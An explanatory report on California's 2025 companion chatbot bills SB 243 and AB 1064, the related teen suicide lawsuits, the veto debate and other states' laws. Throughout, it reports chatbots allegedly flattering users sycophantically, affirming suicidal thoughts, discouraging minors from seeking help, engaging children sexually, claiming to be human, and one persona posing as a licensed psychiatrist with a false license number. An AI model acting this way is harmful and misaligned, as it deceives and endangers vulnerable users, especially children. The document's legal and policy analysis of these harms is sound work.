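# California's Companion Chatbot Bills of 2025: SB 243, AB 1064 and What Followed

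## Companion chatbots, the teenage deaths and the pressure on companies

On 13 October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to AI and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An operator is anyone who makes such a chatbot available to users in California, whether or not they built the model behind it. The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors (anyone under 18) unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms.

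By then, parents had begun suing chatbot companies over their children's deaths. Three of those deaths come up repeatedly in the debate over the bills, and none of the three lawsuits has reached a verdict.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can hold a human-like, continuing relationship with a user. Developers typically build one on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it a fragment at a time, and then add features that make the exchange feel like talking to a person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the main features in *SB 1119* (2026), its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi offer a persona, often with a face, which the user can shape into a friend, lover, mentor or therapist. Some send unprompted notifications, so that the companion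 appears to start the conversation.

Memory matters at least as much as persona. A system that remembers last week's quarrel with a parent can return to it without the user having to explain it again. In September 2025 testimony to the US Senate, Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first of the lawsuits, described this feature as a danger, speaking of memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

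Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It is mostly unintended. After a model's initial training, developers tune it on people's reactions to its answers, and people tend to react well to agreement. The committee cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often, on average, than human answers did. After a single sycophantic exchange, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more certain that they had been right. They also trusted the sycophantic systems more and wanted to use them again, so a company that depends on engagement has little commercial reason to remove the trait.

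General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini have most of these features too. Both write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has likened ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her*. In a well-documented case of sycophancy, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025, four days after release. According to the Assembly's analysis of the vetoed bill, *AB 1064* (2025), the chatbot warmly congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

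A user may start using an assistant for one purpose and later use it for another. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died by suicide at 15 in April 2026, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot later acted as a philosophy mentor and dwelt on dark existential themes. Whatever a court decides about that claim, a user can go from asking for homework help to confiding in a chatbot without a special app, which is why it has been so hard to settle which products a companion chatbot law should cover.

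Fraser and colleagues, whom the committee quotes at length, list comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment as benefits of these systems, and note that many users know no person is there. Knowing this does not prevent attachment. The same researchers worry that a relationship in which young people never have to give anything back may teach them to expect the same from friends. If they are right, labeling a chatbot as an AI addresses only part of the problem.

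### Sewell Setzer and the First Amendment

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking on Character.AI to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and messages later published by newspapers show that he had told it of suicidal thoughts. In October 2024 his mother sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go well beyond what the published messages can prove. She alleges that the company deliberately designed the chatbot to mimic a human relationship, that it drew a child into sexualised exchanges, and that this contributed to his death.

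Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. American courts have long dismissed suits that blame a book, a film or a game for someone's death, and the company argued that a chatbot's output deserved the same protection. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not determine what had happened to Setzer.

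Conway wrote in the order that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. Courthouse News quotes that line but reports her position more broadly, as being that large language models are not speech. She faulted the defendants for listing other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembles them, or why words strung together by a language model are anyone's expression. The Free Speech Center notes that she limited her view to "this stage" and accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. She also let the claims against Google proceed. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

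The free-speech group FIRE thinks Conway got it wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge declines to dismiss a case. The criticism has some merit, since a few paragraphs on a new question give other courts little to build on. The listeners' right, which Conway did recognise, could also give the company much of the protection it wanted from a speaker's right, and a fuller hearing might have ended differently.

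On 7 January 2026, before any fuller hearing, a court filing disclosed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or, for good cause, reopen the suit. The terms were not public at the time. Because of the settlement, no jury weighed the evidence on causation, and the First Amendment ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

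### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer died. Her family's complaint alleges that, over a period of months, Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to withdraw from other people and engaged her in sexual conversation. The suit became public in mid-September 2025, just as AB 1064 reached its final form, so her death could have influenced the governor's decision but is unlikely to have affected the wording of either bill.

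Peralta's case appears to have been settled along with Garcia's. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants settled four other suits at the same time, in New York, Colorado and Texas. In *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits*, Kang (2026) lists two teenagers' suicides among the injuries the agreements cover. Neither account names Peralta, but a Colorado suit over a suicide fits her case closely.

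### Adam Raine and the cases against OpenAI

The Raine case matters most for the later legislation, partly because it concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and partly because it is still pending. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They allege that over several months ChatGPT affirmed his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life.

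In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as writing that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms of use forbid asking for advice on self-harm.

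Both sides therefore accept that Raine discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they disagree about what effect the conversations had. The 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system can recommend a helpline many times and still give replies in between that make matters worse. His earlier history is a bigger problem for the family, who have to show that the chatbot made a difference to someone already at risk. The terms-of-use argument looks weakest when the user is a child in distress, though a court may disagree.

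The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), joined it to eleven other suits against OpenAI so that a single judge could manage them, and paused all of them until that judge took over. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed joining the cases. The lawyers who requested it represent seven of the other plaintiffs, several of them adults. In their petition, they criticize ChatGPT's design in terms that could describe any companion app: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and availability at all hours.

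More suits followed. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen in July, with plaintiffs' lawyers expecting 50 or more and a process that could last years. By 1 December, Focal News counted 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that day that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

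What the families must prove depends partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for a defect that injures someone even if nobody can prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this rule does not apply. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design choice and therefore a defect like any other. If OpenAI wins this point, the families could still claim negligence, but they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

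### How many teenagers use companions

The best-known figures on teenage use come from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064 (in California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it). In a letter supporting the bill, reproduced in the *AB 1064* analysis, the group and its allies wrote that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and that over half used them regularly. The committee instead relies on a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who wrote that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily.

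The two sets of numbers are closer than they look. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It described AI companions as digital friends or characters that one can text or talk with at any time, and asked respondents to exclude homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. "Regularly" meant at least a few times a month. The three-quarters figure therefore includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, while the "over half" who used them regularly is close to Minnesota's "roughly half". Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, since the Minnesota report came out before Common Sense Media began its survey.

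The wording also affects the count. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT at night may or may not be included, depending on whether they think of it as a digital friend. A smaller figure from the same letter is probably more informative for lawmakers. It says that about one in three teenagers use these tools for social or relational purposes. Common Sense Media had a stake in the bill, but nothing in the Minnesota numbers suggests that it overstated teenagers' use of these tools.

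### Regulators and the companies' response

On 11 September 2025, a month before Newsom's decisions, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry by sending orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it require companies to answer detailed written questions about their business without first alleging that any of them broke the law. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm to children before and after release, what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits and what they do with the personal information that users disclose. These studies normally end in a public staff report, which can take years. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and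 published its findings in September 2024.

State attorneys general have pressed companies harder. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They passed on parents' reports that chatbots with adult personas had pursued romances with children, and that others had claimed to be human and to feel abandoned. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main charge, that OpenAI advertised its product as safe when it had reason to know it was harmful. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

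The companies, meanwhile, changed their products, and the largest changes came within a few months of the Raine lawsuit.

- **OpenAI** announced parental controls on 2 September 2025 and released them at the end of that month. A parent can link to a teenager's account, switch off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In January 2026 the company began to roll out age prediction, which estimates from account details and patterns of use whether someone is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. An adult whom it misjudges can verify their age.
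- **Meta** announced controls on 17 October 2025 that let parents restrict the AI characters their teenagers can talk to and see summaries of the topics discussed. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters altogether while it prepared a new version, but left its general assistant open to them.
- **Character.AI** announced on 29 October 2025 that it would bar under-18s, and ended their open-ended chats by 25 November. Minors could still use other features, such as making stories and videos, so the common description of a ban on users under 18 is a little too broad.

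In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed all three companies' measures, along with smaller steps by Google, Snap and xAI. The list is based largely on the companies' announcements and help pages, which can show that a control exists but not how many families use it or how easily a teenager can get around it. The eight states allege in their complaints that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to circumvent and that the company still does too little to find out which of its users are children.

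## SB 243: a duty to disclose and to keep a suicide protocol

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, citing Sewell Setzer's death as his main example. Lawmakers rewrote much of the bill that September, so many descriptions of it no longer match the law. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has six short sections. It requires notices, a suicide protocol and an annual report, but allows operators to offer companion chatbots to children.

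### Which chatbots the law covers

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Human-like features and an ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations count towards that capability. Because the definition depends on what the system is capable of, an operator cannot escape the law just by showing that it built the product for something else. AB 1064 used a different definition.

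The law does not define "social needs". TechNet, a technology trade group, asked whether a chatbot that runs practice job interviews would meet one. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version of the bill, says the term comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow and refers to belonging, which people usually find in friends, partners and family. On that reading, a practice interviewer is outside the law. Courts may consult the analysis but do not have to follow it.

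SB 243 has three exclusions. One covers bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The other two cover some video game characters and some smart speakers.

A game character is excluded only if it is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics. This excludes a blacksmith who talks only about swords, but not a teammate built on a large language model who will also discuss the player's parents' divorce. "Cannot" is a demanding standard, since players enjoy getting characters to go off script. A game about depression could lose the exclusion even if its characters discussed only the game, because that would include discussing mental health.

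The law excludes stand-alone, voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce responses likely to stir emotion. A speaker that sets timers and plays music is exempt, but one that remembers yesterday's conversation and asks how the user's exam went is probably covered. The exclusion changes little, because a device that cannot sustain a relationship probably would not meet the main definition anyway.

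It is less clear whether SB 243 covers a study tutor that remembers the pupil. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that a "study buddy" that keeps up a dialogue could count as a companion. A tutor that can console a pupil after a quarrel with friends is arguably capable of meeting a social need, though remembering that the pupil struggles with fractions does not meet one. The productivity exclusion may not apply, since it covers only bots used solely for that purpose, and how the tutor is used depends partly on the pupil.

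SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, because it can recall earlier chats and people use it for much more than productivity. Trade groups asked lawmakers to exclude general-purpose assistants, but the committee called including them essential, citing a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. The September amendments left the main definition in place. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the law's reach over general-purpose tools as unclear, and no known court ruling has settled the question.

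### What operators owe every user, and what they owe known minors

Operators owe three things to all users, whatever their age:

- a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human;
- a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and whose details the operator must publish;
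- a warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Most people who open ChatGPT know it is an AI, so its operator may not owe them the first notice. In *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, Levi, McTigue and Slawe advise companies to give it to everyone anyway, because the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and users can sue.

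The protocol is the strongest of these duties because an operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that it is much less clear how well the protocol has to work. If OpenAI is right about how often ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help, an operator could probably meet the referral requirement in a case like his. The duty to prevent harmful content goes further, but courts will have to decide how much prevention is enough.

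If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI. During continuing conversations, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Written sexual role-play without such an instruction seems to fall outside this duty, even though sexualised exchanges are central to the complaints against Character.AI. News reports saying that the law restricts "sexually explicit content" in general therefore make it sound broader than it is.

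These extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, a standard lawyers call actual knowledge. They don't cover a child who gave a false birth date, or one the operator could easily have identified but did not. A user who mentions ninth-grade algebra has given a strong hint, but it may not count as knowledge if no employee reads it. ZwillGen, a law firm, also asks when an operator "knows" a user's age. Age prediction of the kind OpenAI uses makes the question more pressing, because it can give an operator reason to think a user is probably 15 without confirming it.

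The standard also gives operators a reason not to ask users their age, since learning it brings new duties. AB 1043, also signed in 2025, may help (Governor of California, 2025). From January 2027, it requires operating systems and app stores to send apps a signal of the user's age range, and a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing that range. Adam's Law goes further and repeals SB 243's known-minor duties. Operators must instead either determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

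### Reports and private lawsuits

From 1 July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The office will publish the data. Referral counts will be hard to interpret because a high count could mean that many users are in distress or that the chatbot is good at detecting distress, while a chatbot that misses most warning signs will have a low count that looks reassuring.

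The July version of the bill would have required operators to report more useful figures: how often they detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law still requires operators to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Oddly, the annual report can't include the results, because it may contain only the referral count and the protocols.

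Enforcement depends mainly on a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public prosecutor. A successful plaintiff can obtain a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 243 creates no civil penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it. Public prosecutors might still be able to pursue violations under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices generally.

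Plaintiffs must prove that the violation caused them an "injury in fact", meaning a real and concrete harm. This could be difficult when the violation is a missing reminder. Because of the $1,000 minimum, they don't have to prove how much the harm was worth.

### Seven hours with an assistant

Suppose a 15-year-old in California talks with a general-purpose assistant for seven hours in a day without a long pause, and the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. If the operator knows the user's age, it must disclose that the assistant is AI, take the measures against sexual content, and send reminders by the third and sixth hours. If it does not know the user's age, it does not have to send the reminders, and it must disclose that the assistant is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. The suicide protocol and the suitability warning apply in both cases.

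Suppose the operator knows the teenager's age but misses both reminders, and the teenager can show that the failures caused an injury. The minimum award is $2,000 if each missed reminder is a separate violation, or $1,000 if a court treats the whole day as one. Actual damages replace either figure if they are higher. At $2,000 a day, thirty such days would come to $60,000 for a single user, before legal fees, and a software fault would probably affect many users at once. ZwillGen warns that damages could build up this way over repeated interactions, but how courts will count violations is untested.

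The operator might also owe no reminders if the teenager took breaks, because the duty applies to "continuing" interactions. The law does not define that term, so four separate sessions of 1 hour 45 minutes each might never trigger a reminder. The operator must provide the reminder "by default", which suggests that someone may be able to switch it off, but the law does not specify who.

### What lawmakers changed in September

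Lawmakers amended SB 243 only once after 3 July, on 4 September, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). They therefore made all the changes between the July version and the law that day, a week before the final votes.

The biggest loss from the bill was a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This was the part of the bill that dealt most directly with what makes these products hard to put down. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines, and the Assembly committee's example for chatbots was an unprompted "I miss you" to a user who had gone quiet. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the bill from that spring, California's pediatricians argued that such tactics could lead to compulsive use, and that companies had long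 used them elsewhere online, harming mental health.

Lawmakers also removed the independent audits, which the Assembly committee had defended as a way to stop companies from "grading their own homework", and cut back the notices. The July version would have required companies to tell every user, at the start of each conversation and again every three hours, that the chatbot was not human.

Limiting the three-hour reminder to known minors made a user's age matter much more. When trade groups complained in July that the bill would force companies to verify ages, the committee could answer that its notices went to users in general, but it could no longer say this after the September change.

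Some changes strengthened the bill by adding measures against sexual content and requiring the suicide protocol to cover what the chatbot produces as well as what a user tells it.

Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill in a letter that appears in the floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The group objected to the weaker notices, the actual-knowledge standard, the exclusions for games and speakers, the loss of audits and the wait until 2027 for reports. It warned that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". Its strongest objection is to the knowledge standard, since an operator can avoid the extra duties by not finding out who its users are. The objection to the exclusions is weaker because both are narrow.

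Common Sense Media withdrew too. *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (Wong and Christopher, 2025) reports that both groups objected to "industry-friendly exemptions". The groups instead backed AB 1064, a stricter bill that Common Sense Media was already sponsoring.

The same amendments won over part of the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed the bill, told CalMatters that the bill would now make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products". TechNet remained opposed because it still considered the definition too broad and wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer. It argued that private suits would punish trivial failures, such as a glitch that delays a reminder. The injury requirement addresses much of this objection to private suits, since a glitch that harms nobody gives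 nobody a claim, but a company may still have to pay lawyers to establish this.

The Assembly passed the bill 59–1 on 10 September, and the Senate approved the amended version 33–3 the next day.

### Whether reminders help

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users a chatbot is not human will keep them from becoming too attached to it, as intended. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Reminders could even make users more attached, because people often confide in a chatbot expecting a machine not to judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Campos-Castillo also told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that reminders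 could distress people who feel they have nobody else, and in some cases increase the risk of suicidal thoughts.

There is fairly good evidence that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that Replika users felt real emotional depth while remaining aware that the chatbot was artificial. The evidence that reminders do harm is weaker. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, surveyed 2,400 people about what they confide to AI. Those who saw it as non-human and also felt that it reasoned as they did had about 11 times the baseline group's odds of deep self-disclosure. But a one-time survey cannot show that these perceptions caused people to confide, and the figure reflects both perceptions together, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a pop-up every three hours.

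Other researchers see more value in reminders. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a researcher named Shen says some users do not realise chatbots are not real, and the team suggests that reminders within the chat could help. The floor analysis of SB 243 describes a Belgian man who came to believe a chatbot was a real person. The law might not have helped him, because an adult gets the notice only if a *reasonable* person would be misled.

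*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* takes a middle position, suggesting that disclosure may need to be ongoing, fit the conversation and come with limits on the interaction itself. SB 243's reminder is ongoing but runs on a timer, so it could appear during homework help or a crisis. The suggestion to take a break is easier to defend because it could interrupt a long session whatever the user believes about the chatbot.

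A chatbot's design probably matters more than either message. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which relationship-seeking chatbots increased every measure of users' attachment, including sadness when conversations ended. The effect was largest when the chatbots were moderately relationship-seeking. This supports the engagement limits that lawmakers dropped more than it supports the required reminders.

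### In force since January 2026

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). No court is known to have applied it, and there appears to be no published study of whether operators comply. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's limits on minors came before that date, so they provide little evidence about the law's effect.

The lack of cases is not very surprising, because Setzer, Peralta and Raine all died before the law existed, and $1,000 adds little to a wrongful-death claim, which SB 243 leaves intact. The law may suit class actions better, where small sums add up across many users, but each of those users would need to have suffered an injury.

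State officials elsewhere have relied on other laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that it misled parents and minors and that children could easily get past its age checks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act. According to the law firm Dechert, that suit concerns a character named "Emilie" that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false license number.

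### Other states' 2025 laws

New York enacted a companion chatbot law in May 2025, before SB 243, though Levi and colleagues call SB 243 the first such state law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 243 was the first with protections specifically for minors. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes it as the first AI chatbot law with a private right of action. Utah, Illinois and Nevada regulated mental-health uses rather than companion chatbots.

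| State | Whom the law covers | What it requires or forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | Notices, a suicide protocol and annual reports, with extra duties to known minors | Injured people, through private suits |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | A suicide protocol, and "not human" notices to users of any age at least every three hours | The attorney general |
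| Utah | Suppliers of chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human, privacy protections and limits on advertising | The state's consumer protection division |
| Illinois | Therapists and anyone offering therapy to the public | Forbids AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions alone, but lets licensed therapists use it for support tasks | The state's professional licensing department |
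| Nevada | AI providers, mental-health professionals and public schools | Forbids presenting AI as able to provide professional mental-health care, and limits its use by therapists and schools | The state, through civil penalties |

New York avoids the problem of actual knowledge by requiring reminders for all users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection applies more strongly to its law, because operators must also tell users that the companion cannot feel human emotion, which a lonely user may find more painful than a suggestion to take a break. The Illinois and Nevada laws better fit a chatbot like "Emilie", but they do much less about a companion that never claims to be a therapist but that a teenager comes to confide in.

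## AB 1064: the "not foreseeably capable" test and the argument over the veto

AB 1064 would have let companies offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of six kinds of harmful conduct. This was stricter than SB 243, which required notices and a suicide protocol. AB 1064's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is a Bay Area Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee.

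### What the final bill required

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces the enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed. It defines a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulates a sustained, humanlike relationship by doing all of the following:

- retaining information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep it going;
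- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond answering them;
- keeping up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A chatbot with only two of these features is outside the bill. The definition also depends on what a system does, whereas SB 243's definition depends on what it can do. AB 1064 excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical help.

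An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to a minor if the chatbot could foreseeably do any of these things:

1. encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
2. offer therapy without direct supervision by a licensed professional, or discourage the child from seeking help;
3. encourage the child to hurt others or break the law;
4. engage in erotic or sexually explicit exchanges;
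5. put validating the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. pursue engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards.

Until the end of 2026, the ban would have applied only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was a minor. From January 2027, it would have applied unless the operator had "reasonably determined" that the user was an adult. Operators could then no longer have avoided the ban by not asking users' ages, but it would not have applied if a child had fooled a reasonable age check.

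The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. Offering the chatbot was itself the violation, so the state could have acted before any child was hurt. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant.

Lawmakers arrived at this version late. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) described a much wider bill in July. Besides chatbots, its "covered products" included AI systems that gave children social scores, assessed their emotions, collected their biometric data or scraped images of their faces. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), amendments on 5 September removed those other products, the limits on training AI with children's data and the protections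 for whistleblowers, and replaced the chatbot provisions. Under the July text, the test would have been whether a chatbot could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment", which is much harder to judge than whether it encourages drinking alcohol.

The Senate passed the bill 31–6 and the Assembly 60–8, according to Josh Tosney's Assembly analysis, *Governor's Veto* (2025). Three Assembly members who had voted no in June voted yes in September. Both margins exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but lawmakers did not attempt an override. They took the veto off their agenda on 22 January 2026, according to the bill history in *AB 1064*.

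### The case for the veto

Newsom's veto message is short and does not identify the provision he found too broad. He wrote that the bill's restrictions on conversational AI "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on its use by minors. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave the more detailed argument in letters to lawmakers and the governor. Combined, their case has four premises:

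1. The definition covers general-purpose assistants. The coalition argued this directly, and Newsom seems to have assumed it.
2. No operator can show that a generative model is not foreseeably capable of the listed conduct. This comes from the coalition.
3. Faced with the penalties, operators would exclude minors. The coalition predicted this, and Newsom thought it possible.
4. Exclusion would hurt minors more than using chatbots under SB 243. This is mainly Newsom's argument, though the coalition also listed tools that students would lose.

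### Whether the bill covered general-purpose assistants

Committee staff partly conceded this point. *Governor's Veto* says the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots" if they simulate sustained humanlike relationships, and gives the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used as an example. The bill's findings also state that companion features regularly appear in products not meant to meet social needs, so its coverage of some assistants was deliberate.

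The coalition made a much broader claim in its veto request of 19 September, arguing that the bill might cover "effectively all chatbots" (CCIA, 2025). It reasoned that even a chatbot that asked whether the user needed anything could be asking an emotional question, because a need is a kind of desire and a desire is arguably an emotion. That is a stretch, but the request also gives the better example of a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state, which mental-health professionals often recommend. If the chatbot also remembered and discussed the entries, it could well have all three features, though a translation tool would not.

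Parts of the letter address wording that lawmakers had already deleted, such as a restriction on products "intended to be used by or on" a child. The letter's example of a tech support bot is also weak, because the final bill excluded customer service and technical assistance.

An operator could also have taken an assistant outside the bill by removing one of the three features for minors. This is only a reading of the text, since nobody on either side appears to have argued it publicly. CCIA came close to this argument when it accepted that a chatbot "explicitly configured to retain no context" would lack the first feature. Memory looks like the easiest feature to remove, since OpenAI already lets parents switch it off.

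This approach might not work, because the bill refers to "prior interactions or user sessions", and a court might count earlier messages in the same conversation as prior interactions. Any chatbot able to follow a conversation would then have the first feature. An operator could instead try to stop the chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions, but a model trained to sound warm might still ask some.

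### Dieting, Santa Claus and a dying parent

The coalition gave three examples, reproduced in *Governor's Veto*, to show that no general-purpose model could pass the test.

In the first, a user asks for weight-loss tips. The coalition argued that ordinary advice could count as encouragement if the user had an eating disorder, even if the chatbot had no way of knowing. This seems to misread the bill, because sensible advice about meals does not normally "encourage" disordered eating. The answer would be different if the chatbot congratulated a teenager who described starving themselves.

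The coalition's best example is a seven-year-old asking ChatGPT whether Santa is real. A chatbot that says yes is arguably putting the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy, and the bill makes no exception for harmless fictions. The chatbot could suggest asking a parent, but a law on suicide and sexual exploitation should not make that workaround necessary. The text does seem to cover this example, although a family could not sue without actual harm and no attorney general is likely to bring the case.

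Finally, the coalition asked whether a chatbot should "coldly" give an accurate answer when a child asks if their sick parent will die. The bill doesn't require the chatbot to be cold or to make a prediction. A chatbot usually doesn't know the prognosis, so it can kindly and truthfully tell the child that it doesn't know, and suggest talking to a trusted adult. The bill would forbid it from promising a recovery just because the child wants one, which seems reasonable.

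NetChoice, another technology trade group, objected more broadly to the rule on accuracy. Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, argued that it would make the government the judge of what is true and would burden expressions of religious faith that nobody can fact-check. Lilly overstates the bill by saying it required chatbots to "prioritize factual accuracy", since it only restricted putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety. Still, a court would sometimes have to decide what was accurate, and the First Amendment makes that risky for a state.

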